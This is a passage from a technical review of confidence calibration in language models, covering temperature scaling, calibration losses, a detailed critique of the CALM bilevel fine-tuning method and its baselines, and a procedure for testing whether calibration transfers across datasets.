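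Unequal multipliers cause a problem for calibration that a single temperature does not. Suppose that A and B are each right half the time, with multipliers of 1 and 2 and no offsets. The loss is lowest whenever $z_A = 2z_B$, so a model with logits of 0 and 0 has the same loss as one with logits of 4 and 2. If the user leaves out the multipliers at test time, the first model gives A a probability of 50% and the second gives it 88%. The probabilities without multipliers therefore depend on where training started and how it proceeded. If the user keeps the multipliers, both models give A a probability of 50%.

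### Evidence against calibration losses

A loss that makes a model less overconfident may also make it harder to calibrate after training. Ray and Srivastava cite Wang and colleagues (2021) for the related argument that overconfidence is not always harmful. This is clearest when the gaps between logits carry information about difficulty.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard two-option questions, and a model answers 88% of the easy ones and 73% of the hard ones correctly. Its logit gaps are 8 on the easy questions and 4 on the hard ones after ordinary training, but 1.5 and 1.3 after training with a loss that discourages confidence.

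| Training | conf-ECE without a temperature | Fitted temperature | conf-ECE with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.19 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Discourages confidence | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

Ordinary training leaves the model much more overconfident than the other loss does, but its gaps are in the right proportion, so one temperature corrects both groups. The other loss makes the gaps so similar that no temperature can correct both. Comparing the two models without a temperature would therefore rank them wrongly for anyone who plans to fit one. A study can test whether real losses compress the gaps this much by fitting a temperature to every model it compares.

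The subtitle of *VOLTA*, "The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Auxiliary Losses for Calibrated Deep Learning", overstates the paper's evidence. Ray and Srivastava removed four extra losses, one at a time, from their image classifier. The losses encouraged a wide margin between classes, varied class representations, accurate reconstruction of those representations, and similar features for images of the same class. The calibration error after each removal was between 0.0225 and 0.0238, compared with 0.0244 for the full model, and none of the differences was significant.

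None of the four losses is label smoothing, focal loss or a confidence penalty. The experiment also used only CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and a small network on top of features from a frozen image model. Each version was run only three times, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects. The description of the full model is also inconsistent. It includes the four losses in one place but not in another, and if the model already lacks them, removing them would change nothing. The full model's calibration error is 0.0244 in this experiment but about 0.010 in the main results.

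One loss in the same paper directly discourages extreme logits. It is part of Taylor-Sensus, a method Ray and Srivastava used for comparison, and it adds a tenth of the variance of the logits to the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-10, Taylor-Sensus had a calibration error of 0.089, compared with 0.027 for a fitted temperature. The error could well be underconfidence, because with ten classes this penalty holds confidence to a little over 90% even for answers that are always right. A weaker penalty might have done better, but Ray and Srivastava report only this strength.

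## Learning the loss temperatures during fine-tuning

A loss with a multiplier and an offset for every token has tens or hundreds of thousands of values to set, too many to choose by hand. In August 2026, Jin and colleagues published CALM (Calibration for Large Models via Bilevel Optimization), which sets them automatically during fine-tuning. CALM trains the model's weights on labelled responses in the usual way, while adjusting the multipliers and offsets to make the model less confident on inputs held back from training.

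### Three suspected causes of poor transfer

Jin and colleagues designed CALM to address three possible reasons why a fitted temperature works badly on other data. The simplest is that one number isn't enough, so CALM gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset inside the loss. Below, $\alpha$ stands for all the multipliers and offsets, $\theta$ for the model's weights, and $f_{\alpha,\theta}$ for the probabilities they produce. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so its $\alpha$ contains 64,000 numbers. Llama's contains about 256,000.

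Another possible cause is that temperature scaling does not change the weights. Jin and colleagues accept that a finished model may have no temperature that suits every dataset, but they suppose that another model of similar accuracy does. CALM therefore trains the weights along with $\alpha$. This is the most promising of the three changes, because when a model produces the same logits on two datasets, only different weights can separate them. Jin and colleagues did not test the idea directly, which they could have done by fitting a temperature to the CALM model on one dataset and checking whether it also suited another.

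The last cause they suspect is overfitting to the labels in the calibration set. CALM replaces the log-likelihood of the right answers with the entropy $H$ of the model's probabilities, which requires no labels and is the same quantity that a confidence penalty rewards. With four options, entropy is 0 when the model is certain and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ when it gives each option 25%. Raising the entropy makes an overconfident model less confident, and at some point its confidence may match its accuracy.

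Maximising entropy has no stopping point until every option has the same probability. If a model produces the same logits on an easy dataset and a hard one, the entropy is identical on both, so maximising it flattens the probabilities equally on each. Overfitting was also the least likely of the three causes, and the remedy for it removes the labels, which are the only information about how accurate the model is.

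Jin and colleagues acknowledge that entropy alone could overshoot and damage the model. They bring labels back by requiring the weights to minimise the ordinary training loss, whatever the multipliers and offsets are.

### One optimisation inside another

The result is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation whose constraint is itself an optimisation:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H\bigl(f_{\alpha,\theta(\alpha)}(\cdot\mid x_i)\bigr) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\alpha) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln f_{\alpha,\theta}(y_j\mid x_j)$$

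The lower level, on the right, fits the weights to $n$ labelled training examples for a given $\alpha$. The upper level then searches for the $\alpha$ whose trained model has the highest entropy on $m$ held-out inputs. Ordinary temperature scaling has the same two stages, but it runs each once, and its upper stage uses labels to fit a single temperature.

In the ideal case, a network that can produce any logits cancels the multipliers and offsets in the loss, so $f_{\alpha,\theta(\alpha)}$ equals the true probabilities for every $\alpha$. The entropy is then the same for every $\alpha$, and the upper level cannot change it by choosing a different one. CALM can make a difference only because real training falls short of this ideal, for example by stopping early, using limited data or updating only a small set of added weights.

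When training data is limited, many sets of weights may fit it equally well but differ in how confident they are on other inputs. Among these, the upper level favours a model that is less confident on the held-out inputs. This preference is reasonable when models are usually overconfident, but it does not identify the model with the right amount of confidence.

An earlier bilevel method, from *Exploring the Potential of Bilevel Optimization for Calibrating Neural Networks* (Sanguin, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2025), used labels at the upper level. It gave each training example its own weight in the loss. The lower level trained a small network on the weighted examples, and the upper level adjusted the weights so that the network's confidence predicted which of its answers on a labelled validation set were right. This objective does have a stopping point, because it penalises both underconfidence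 and overconfidence.

They tested the method on four artificial datasets of points in a plane and one on blood alcohol levels, each with 700 training, 300 validation and 1,000 test examples. They compared it with isotonic regression, a post-hoc correction that adjusts confidence using a step function fitted to the validation labels.

| Dataset | Error, ordinary training | Error, isotonic regression | Error, bilevel | Accuracy, ordinary → bilevel |
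|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs, less overlap | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 94.0% → 93.1% |
| Blobs, more overlap | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.016 | 87.6% → 85.9% |
| Spirals, less overlap | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 91.0% → 92.3% |
| Spirals, more overlap | 0.109 | 0.143 | 0.067 | 81.5% → 80.1% |
| Blood alcohol | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 98.9% → 99.4% |

The bilevel method had a lower calibration error than ordinary training on all five datasets, and isotonic regression had a lower error than the bilevel method only on the blood alcohol dataset. The training weights were near 1 for points well inside a class and 0.5 or lower for many points near a boundary, which widened the region where the network's predictions were uncertain. Sanguin and colleagues did not try temperature scaling. Calibration and test data came from the same source, so the experiment does not test whether the calibration transfers to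 other data. Their algorithm differentiates through the whole inner training run, which is feasible for a small network but requires far too much compute for a language model.

### One update, step by step

The trained weights depend on $\alpha$, so calculating how a small change in a multiplier affects the entropy requires knowing how it would change those weights. This is computationally demanding because the exact formula requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per trainable weight. With 100 million trainable weights, this matrix would have $10^{16}$ entries.

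Jin and colleagues avoid it with a version of BOME (Bilevel Optimization Made Easy), an algorithm that Liu and colleagues published in 2022. It replaces the condition that the weights are optimal with a measure of how far they are from optimal:

$$q(\alpha,\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tr}}(\theta;\alpha) - \min_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{tr}}(\theta';\alpha)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tr}}$ is the training loss. The residual $q$ is never negative, and it is zero when the weights are the best possible for the current $\alpha$. Each update then has four steps:

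1. Copy the model and train the copy for a short while, 20 batches in the experiments, with $\alpha$ fixed. The copy's training loss is an estimate of the minimum.
2. Compute two gradients with respect to $\alpha$ and $\theta$ together: $g_{\text{ent}}$, the gradient of the negative entropy on held-out inputs, and $g_q$, the gradient of the estimated residual.
3. Combine them into a direction $d = g_{\text{ent}} + \lambda g_q$, with the weight

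$$\lambda = \max\left(\frac{\gamma\lVert g_q\rVert^2 - \langle g_q, g_{\text{ent}}\rangle}{\lVert g_q\rVert^2},\; 0\right)$$

4. Move $\alpha$ and $\theta$ a small distance against $d$.

The formula for $\lambda$ gives the direction closest to the entropy gradient that still reduces the residual at a minimum rate, which $\gamma$ controls. Jin and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5.

Take a problem with one multiplier and one network weight, and write each gradient as a pair of numbers in that order. Let the entropy gradient be $(1, 0)$ and the residual gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The squared length of the residual gradient is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and the product of the two gradients is $-0.6$. The negative product means that they conflict: a step that raises the entropy would also make the weights less optimal. The weight and direction are

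$$\lambda = \frac{0.5\times 1 - (-0.6)}{1} = 1.1, \qquad d = (1,0) + 1.1\times(-0.6,\,0.8) = (0.34,\,0.88)$$

With a step size of 0.1, following the entropy gradient alone would raise entropy by about 0.1 and the residual by 0.06. The combined direction raises entropy by only 0.034 but lowers the residual by 0.05. If the residual gradient were $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the entropy gradient would already reduce the residual fast enough, so $\lambda$ would be zero and the update would follow the entropy gradient alone.

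These figures assume the same step size for $\alpha$ and $\theta$. Jin and colleagues used learning rates for the weights 10 to 10,000 times those for the multipliers and offsets, so the minimum rate in the formula does not strictly apply.

Anyone who reimplements the method should also check the residual, because the printed algorithm differs from the derivation before it. In the algorithm, the second term uses the current value of $\alpha$ as a constant, so its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero, and the update would train the multipliers and offsets to lower the training loss directly. In the derivation, the second term is a minimum that depends on $\alpha$, and its derivative cancels most of the first term's. This may be only a slip in notation, but the two versions would give different multipliers and offsets.

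### Results on exam questions

The main experiment tests transfer. Jin and colleagues trained the same four aligned models on about 48,000 Alpaca examples and tested them on the multiple-choice questions from their temperature scaling tests.

| Model | conf-ECE, uncorrected | conf-ECE, CALM | cw-ECE, uncorrected | cw-ECE, CALM | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
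| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.062 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.091 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 0.172 | 0.088 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

CALM lowered conf-ECE for every model and beat a temperature fitted on Alpaca for all but OLMo. Jin and colleagues also say CALM had the best classwise error on OLMo, but their results show that the uncorrected model's was slightly lower and temperature scaling's was lower still, at 0.081. Offsets could in principle correct OLMo's apparent preference for certain answer letters, but Alpaca has no answer letters, so neither the training loss nor the entropy indicates how A should compare with B on an exam.

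Mistral had the largest reduction in calibration error but also the largest loss of accuracy, since CALM made it get eight more questions wrong out of every hundred. If all the calibration error is overconfidence, Mistral's average confidence fell from about 93% to about 60%. Most people would rather have the original answers with corrected confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue for controlling for accuracy when comparing the calibration of language models, and Mistral is a good example of why.

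Jin and colleagues also measured average accuracy on five standard benchmarks of language understanding. After training on Alpaca, it fell by 5.8 points for Llama, 2.1 for Mistral and 0.3 for Vicuna, and it stayed the same for OLMo.

When training and test questions came from the same sources, temperature scaling was better calibrated on every model:

| Model | conf-ECE, uncorrected | conf-ECE, CALM | conf-ECE, temperature | cw-ECE, CALM | cw-ECE, temperature | Accuracy, CALM |
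|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.022 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 68.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 45.7% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.086 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.088 | 62.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.253 | 0.056 | 0.133 | 0.047 | 60.9% |

CALM barely changed Llama's conf-ECE and reduced Mistral's by only a quarter. But it raised accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points on all four models, which temperature scaling cannot do. It also had a slightly lower classwise error than temperature scaling on Vicuna and OLMo. Accuracy on the five standard benchmarks did not fall for any model.

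In the two tables, Llama and Mistral were much better calibrated on exam questions after training on Alpaca (0.105 and 0.082) than after training on exam questions (0.175 and 0.253). Training on exam questions should have helped more if CALM worked by teaching the model how its confidence should relate to its accuracy. More likely, training on answer letters makes a model more confident as it memorises them, which works against the entropy term. Training on Alpaca doesn't have this effect, and it may lower confidence in the letters simply by disturbing what the model had learned.

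### How stable the results are

The repeated runs support the same conclusion. Jin and colleagues trained each model on Alpaca with three random seeds, using the settings they had already selected. The table gives means and standard deviations, along with the learning rate for the model's weights.

| Model | Learning rate for weights | conf-ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.01 | 0.110 ± 0.085 | 61.9% ± 3.2 |
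| Vicuna-7B | 0.001 | 0.040 ± 0.002 | 45.0% ± 0.1 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.001 | 0.089 ± 0.002 | 59.0% ± 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.149 ± 0.121 | 51.1% ± 0.7 |

Results for Vicuna and OLMo barely changed between runs, but those for Llama and Mistral varied so much that a single run is weak evidence. Three runs with a mean of 0.149 and a standard deviation of 0.121 must include at least one with an error of about 0.22 or more, so the 0.082 in the main results came from a lucky run. Llama's mean classwise error was 0.089, compared with 0.062 in the main results and 0.093 without correction, so most of that improvement disappeared.

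The two unstable models also lost the most accuracy, and both were trained with a learning rate of 0.01, 100 times the rate Jin and colleagues used for their label-smoothing and CFT baselines. A rate this high can move a model far from where it started, and a partly damaged model may well be less confident. The high rate can't be the whole explanation, because all four models were trained at the same rate on the exam questions without losing accuracy. But those runs were much shorter, with 2,000 training questions instead of 48,000 examples.

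### Where the lower confidence comes from

Learning the multipliers and offsets distinguishes CALM from other methods, but they can hardly have been responsible for Mistral's improvement. Their learning rate was $10^{-6}$. Jin and colleagues list AdamW as the optimiser for all their trained methods, and it changes a parameter by at most about its learning rate at each step. Five passes over the Alpaca examples in batches of 16 make about 15,000 steps, so no multiplier or offset could have moved by more than about 0.015. If the multipliers started at 1, as in an ordinary loss, they could have fallen only to about 0.985, but the temperature that calibrated Mistral on exam questions was 6.44, equivalent to a multiplier of 0.16.

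Nearly all of the change must therefore have come from the weights, and the algorithm does act on them directly. In the bilevel problem as stated, entropy can influence the weights only through $\alpha$. In the practical algorithm, the update applies to both, so the weights move against

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{tr}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ is the negative entropy. Dividing by $\lambda$ shows that this is the same direction as ordinary training with a confidence penalty of weight $1/\lambda$, except that CALM measures the entropy on held-out inputs and recomputes the weight at every step. In the worked example, $1/\lambda$ is 0.91.

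This matters for the paper's claim that no fixed confidence penalty can match the bilevel method, because the two fixed weights Jin and colleagues tried, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, were too small to have much effect. CALM's penalty would be as weak as $10^{-5}$ only if $\lambda$ were 100,000, which requires an entropy gradient roughly 100,000 times as long as the residual gradient. If the two gradients point in opposite directions and the entropy gradient is ten times as long, $\lambda$ is 10.5 and the penalty's weight is about 0.1. CALM's penalty was therefore probably thousands of times stronger than the fixed ones for much of training.

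The adaptive weight may still help, because $\lambda$ rises when raising the entropy would increase the training loss more. A fair test would include fixed penalties between about 0.01 and 1.

The failed penalty is informative in another way. At such tiny weights it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, so it shows how much of CALM's gain needs no special method:

| Model | conf-ECE, uncorrected | conf-ECE, negligible penalty | conf-ECE, CALM |
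|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.143 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.210 | 0.082 |

Effectively plain fine-tuning achieved about half of CALM's reduction in error for Llama, Vicuna and Mistral, but it made OLMo's calibration worse. The comparison is approximate, because the penalty runs lasted 30 passes instead of 5 and used different learning rates. Mistral's accuracy also fell further in the penalty run, to 44.2%.

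A second ablation, called Iterate, alternated between training the weights and adjusting the multipliers and offsets, without the residual that links the two. Its accuracy after training on Alpaca fell to 39.6% for Llama, 31.5% for Vicuna and 25.8% for Mistral, which is close to guessing. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the link is necessary. But Iterate also differs in that its upper level includes the labelled loss as well as the entropy, it makes only one upper-level step per pass, and a complete run takes about five minutes. The results therefore don't show which difference caused the low accuracy.

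In the last ablation, Jin and colleagues replaced the separate multipliers and offsets on Mistral with one of each. A shared offset cancels in the softmax, so this leaves one learned temperature. The single temperature gave a conf-ECE of 0.314 and an accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 0.082 and 51.6% for the full set of parameters. They attribute the difference to miscalibration that varies between answer letters, which a single temperature cannot correct.

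The single-temperature run barely changed the model, since the error was 0.335 and the accuracy 59.8% without correction. Learning a separate value for each token clearly affected training, because accuracy was close to 51% in all three seeds of the full version. But the error of 0.082 came from a lucky run, and at least one other seed had an error much closer to the single temperature's 0.314. The multipliers and offsets could move by only 0.015, so it is doubtful that they corrected the letters one by one. They may have affected the weights indirectly, because their gradients enter the formula for $\lambda$.

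Jin and colleagues do not state whether they keep the multipliers and offsets when they test the model, though the algorithm returns them along with the weights. Keeping them would add almost no computation, because a developer can multiply each token's row of the output layer by its multiplier and add its offset. Whether they are kept should make little difference for Mistral. For Llama and OLMo, the learning rate for these parameters was $10^{-4}$, so they could have moved by as much as 1.5. An offset that favours A over B by 1 turns equal probabilities into 73% and 27%. Someone who used the weights without the multipliers and offsets could therefore get different confidence from the published results, and sometimes different answers.

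### The labels used to choose the settings

Entropy contains no information about accuracy, so how far CALM lowers confidence has to depend on something else. In these experiments, it depends partly on the choice of learning rates. Jin and colleagues trained each model on Alpaca with 12 combinations, using three rates for the weights and four for the multipliers and offsets. They kept the combination with the lowest conf-ECE among those with at least 80% of the original accuracy. On exam questions, they tried six combinations.

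The entropy term needs no labels, but the complete procedure does, because computing conf-ECE requires correct answers. The paper does not name the data used to select the settings. But the scores listed for the selected settings match the reported test results to the last digit for all four models in both experiments. Either the settings were selected on the test questions, or they were selected on other data and the selection table lists the test scores.

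Selecting on the test questions would make the results look better than they are, particularly for models whose error varies a lot between runs. The best of 12 noisy runs will usually have a lower error than the same setting gets when repeated. Mistral fits this pattern, with a reported error of 0.082 and a mean of 0.149 over three seeds.

If CALM's settings depended on labelled exam questions, that would also change what "out-of-domain" means. CALM trained on Alpaca, but its settings would have used information from the target dataset, while the temperature fitted on Alpaca used no exam questions. Someone with labelled exam questions could instead fit a temperature on them. In the same paper, this gave a lower conf-ECE and classwise error than CALM's Alpaca version on every model, and it left accuracy unchanged.

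CALM would have a clear advantage if the same settings worked for any model, since nobody would then need labels from the target, but the selected settings do not suggest that they would. For training on Alpaca, each of the four models had a different combination, and the learning rate for the multipliers and offsets ranged from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$. Jin and colleagues could test whether settings transfer by choosing them on three models and applying them to the fourth, or by choosing them on one set of questions and testing on another.

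### The weak CFT baseline

The closest alternative to CALM is calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which trains the model on the answer letter. CFT was one of the better methods in the paper that introduced it, but in the CALM paper it made calibration worse for three of the four models when they were trained and tested on exam questions.

| | CFT in Xiao and colleagues' paper | CFT in the CALM paper |
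|---|---|---|
| conf-ECE, Llama | 0.024 | 0.241 |
| conf-ECE, Vicuna | 0.038 | 0.239 |
| conf-ECE, OLMo | 0.054 | 0.237 |
| conf-ECE, Mistral | 0.065 | 0.245 |
| Gain in accuracy | 1 to 4 points | 5 to 12 points |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 2 | 16 |
| Training questions | 3,000 | 2,000 |

The likely cause of the tenfold difference on Llama is the learning rate, which was 20 times as high in the later paper as the one Xiao and colleagues used. CFT's loss makes a model overconfident once it begins to memorise its training questions. The larger gains in accuracy suggest that the later version learned much more from its training questions and went well past the point where calibration was best. The later paper also added ARC-Challenge to the test questions, but that cannot account for such a large difference.

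However, the training differed less than the learning rates did. The original version made about 7,500 updates (five passes over 3,000 questions in batches of 2), while the later one made about 625 (five passes over 2,000 questions in batches of 16). Multiplying the updates by the learning rate gives 0.038 for the original version and 0.063 for the later one, so the total distance the weights could move was less than twice as large in the later version. Larger batches also make the gradients less noisy, so the weights move more consistently in one direction. These factors may be enough to explain the result, but nobody has tested them separately.

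The later version also adds a term that pulls confidence towards the accuracy of each bin. With the published settings, this term has a thousandth of the weight of the ordinary loss, so it can't have had much effect. In effect, the baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on answer letters at a learning rate that nobody had tuned for calibration. Jin and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0001 for CFT in every experiment, while the settings for CALM were chosen from 6 or 12 combinations. The two papers share several authors, who presumably had access to the original settings.

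For exam questions, the comparison does not show that CALM is better than CFT. On data from the same sources, the original CFT results are better than CALM's for Llama, OLMo and Mistral and equal for Vicuna. A direct comparison would require running both methods on the same questions, with CFT at its original learning rate.

### Written answers

The paper's best-controlled test of transfer uses written answers. Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, so only the questions changed. They measured confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that had the same meaning, as in their label-smoothing test. With CFT, for each model, they chose the best of three weights for the calibration term.

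| Model | Uncorrected | CALM | Confidence penalty | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.144 | 0.160 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.111 | 0.087 |
| Average | 0.085 | 0.067 | 0.102 | 0.111 |

CALM has the lowest average error and is the only method that improves on the original models on average. The gain comes from Vicuna and Mistral, since the errors for Llama and OLMo hardly changed. The confidence penalty did better than CALM on Vicuna. The test used only 300 questions, too few to take differences of one or two hundredths seriously. Jin and colleagues state that CALM matched or exceeded the original models' accuracy on TriviaQA, but they give no figures. They also describe training on each dataset and testing on the other, but report results in only one direction.

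The comparison is missing temperature scaling, the method that CALM is meant to replace. Temperature can change confidence based on repeated samples because it applies while the model generates them. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with 90% probability and "Lyon" with 10%, each as a single token. At a temperature of 1, about 18 of 20 samples will be "Paris". At a temperature of 2, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and about 15 of 20 will be "Paris". *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling* evaluates several forms of temperature scaling for this kind of confidence on multiple question-answering datasets, and describes temperature as a simple yet effective way to improve it.

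Fitting a temperature on PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA would have been the natural test of the paper's central claim, since the temperature would not have had the disadvantage of moving from written instructions to answer letters. It might have transferred well enough to match CALM. If it had failed, the result would have supported CALM much more strongly.

### What it costs

Jin and colleagues give approximate costs for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on one A100, a data-centre graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory:

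| Method | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | under 1 minute | 15 GB |
| Iterate | 5 minutes | 20 GB |
| Label smoothing | 10 minutes | 20 GB |
| Confidence penalty | 35 minutes | 20 GB |
| CALM | 2 hours | 38 GB |

CALM takes longer because it trains a copy of the model to estimate the residual, and storing that copy nearly doubles the memory it needs. It uses 38 gigabytes, which almost fills the card, so a larger model would need different hardware. A single run takes two hours, so trying all 12 combinations of learning rates would take about 24 hours per model. After training, the model runs as fast as before.

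Using one graphics card for a day is reasonable for a developer who will release a model to many users, provided the calibration carries over to those users' questions. So far the evidence that it does comes from one pooled set of exam questions and 300 trivia questions, and no other group appears to have published a replication.

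## How to test whether calibration transfers

Jin and colleagues hoped that CALM would produce models that a single temperature could calibrate on every dataset, but they did not test this. A direct test needs several datasets but little extra computation, because most of the work is fitting temperatures.

### The procedure

1. Collect labelled datasets in the formats the model will meet in use. Keep at least one whole dataset out of training, temperature fitting and the choice of settings such as the learning rate. Three is better, because the last step compares datasets.
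2. Search everything used in steps 3 and 4 for copies of the held-out questions.
3. Train the model on the remaining datasets.
4. Fit a temperature for the original model on the same labels that the training used.
5. On each held-out dataset, measure the calibration error of the original model without a temperature, with the temperature from step 4, and with a temperature fitted on the held-out dataset itself. Measure the trained model on the same questions.
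6. Fit a temperature to the trained model on each held-out dataset and compare the values.

The search in step 2 has to cover the data used to fit the temperature as well as the training data. Rafe and Das searched decider-2b's training data for their 800 CLINC-150 test requests and found no exact copies, 5 matches after ignoring case and punctuation, and 20 near copies. But the developer had fitted the model's temperature on a different collection, which contained 201 of the 800 requests.

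The temperature fitted on the held-out dataset in step 5 shows the best that a single temperature can do there, as measured by log-likelihood. It should not be scored on the questions used to fit it. Rafe and Das split the data into five parts, fit the temperature on four and apply it to the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so every question is scored with a temperature fitted on other questions.

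The results in the CALM paper are enough to assemble this comparison for exam questions. The figures below are averages over the four models.

| Version | Average conf-ECE |
|---|---|
| Original model, no temperature | 0.171 |
| Original model, temperature fitted on Alpaca | 0.170 |
| Original model, temperature fitted on exam questions | 0.042 |
| CALM, trained on Alpaca | 0.078 |

CALM achieved 72% of the improvement that a temperature fitted on exam questions would bring, or 57% using averages over three seeds. The comparison does not fully follow the procedure, because the exam questions may have influenced CALM's settings and Alpaca has no answer letters. A temperature fitted on a different set of exam questions would have been a much stronger baseline.

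### Refitting the temperature after training

If training has produced a model that needs only one temperature, the temperatures fitted in step 6 should be close together, though not necessarily close to 1. If they are all near 2, for example, the developer can store a temperature of 2 with the model, and users need no labels to calibrate it.

In this invented example, every question has two options, and the logit gap is the same for all questions in a dataset. Training changes the gaps but not the model's answers, so accuracy stays at 88% on history, 76% on medicine and 64% on law.

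| Model | Dataset | Logit gap | Error without a temperature | Fitted temperature | Error with the history temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | History | 5.0 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Original | Medicine | 4.6 | 0.23 | 4.0 | 0.10 |
| Original | Law | 4.2 | 0.35 | 7.3 | 0.20 |
| Trained, passes | History | 4.0 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Trained, passes | Medicine | 2.4 | 0.16 | 2.1 | 0.01 |
| Trained, passes | Law | 1.1 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
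| Trained, fails | History | 2.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trained, fails | Medicine | 1.9 | 0.11 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Trained, fails | Law | 1.8 | 0.22 | 3.1 | 0.22 |

Without a temperature, the model that fails has the lower average error (0.11 against 0.12), so someone who stopped at step 5 would choose it. But its training only shrank all the gaps by about the same factor, as a temperature does. Its highest fitted temperature is 3.1 times its lowest, compared with 2.9 times for the original model. The model that passes has learned to be less confident on the subjects it knows less well, and the temperature fitted on history works almost perfectly on the other two subjects.

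Fitted temperatures are uncertain estimates, especially on hard datasets. With 500 law questions, the 95% range for the passing model's temperature is about 1.5 to 2.8, compared with 1.8 to 2.3 for 500 history questions. When accuracy is nearer to 50%, a few extra right or wrong answers can change the best temperature substantially. The last column of the table is a useful check because two temperatures may differ by chance or with little effect on the error.

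The CALM paper lists fitted temperatures only for the models before training. Rafe and Das come closer to this test because they refitted the temperature of several fine-tuned decision models on each kind of task. For Nimble-9B, which normally runs at a temperature of 1, refitting lowered the error from 0.057 to 0.026 on workflow decisions, from 0.069 to 0.037 on CLINC-150, and from 0.285 to 0.031 on the social-science tasks. A model that needs so much more correction on one group of tasks probably fails the test, though the number of options also differs between the groups. Fine-tuning did not consistently improve calibration. All the fine-tuned models built on Qwen3.5 were better calibrated than their starting models on workflow decisions but worse calibrated when predicting personal attacks.

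### How much of a calibration error is noise

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a conf-ECE above zero on a finite test. If it answers 30 questions with 80% confidence, it probably won't get exactly 24 right. It may get 22 or 27. Conf-ECE uses the absolute value of the error in each bin, so a surplus of correct answers in one bin does not cancel a shortfall in another.

The size of the effect follows from the normal approximation. In a bin with $n$ answers and true accuracy $a$, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, and the average absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8$ times that. With $M$ equally full bins of similar accuracy and $N$ questions in total,

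$$\mathbb{E}[\text{conf-ECE}] \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,a(1-a)}{N}}$$

With ten bins and an accuracy of 0.8, this gives 0.058 for 300 questions and 0.023 for 2,000. Getting it down to 0.01 would take about 10,000 questions.

This matters for CALM's free-form result, in which the average error on 300 questions fell from 0.085 to 0.067 after training. Under the same assumptions, a perfectly calibrated model would usually have an error between 0.03 and 0.09 on a test this size. The errors of Llama, OLMo and Mistral fall in this range both before and after training. The test therefore cannot show that these three models were miscalibrated before training, and it leaves little room to show an improvement. Only Vicuna's errors, 0.142 before and 0.111 after, are clearly too high to be noise.

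The estimate depends on how the answers fill the bins. If 200 of the 300 answers are in the top bin with 95% accuracy, and the other 100 are spread evenly over the five bins from 0.3 to 0.8, the expected error of a perfectly calibrated model is about 0.04 instead of 0.06. To get the figure for a particular test, one can keep the model's actual confidences, randomly mark each answer right with probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, and compute conf-ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows which conf-ECE values are compatible with perfect calibration.

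Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, ran simulations with confidences modelled on real image classifiers and found that the bias in estimated calibration error is worst for perfectly calibrated models. The better a method calibrates a model, the more the measurement understates the method's advantage. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the bias can differ between models, so it does not necessarily cancel in a comparison.

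Both works use debiased estimates, which subtract an approximation of the noise. The version in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* simulates new accuracies around the observed ones, measures the average increase in error, and subtracts it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the result can be slightly negative. It recommends debiasing when testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests using the ordinary estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

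### Choosing the bins

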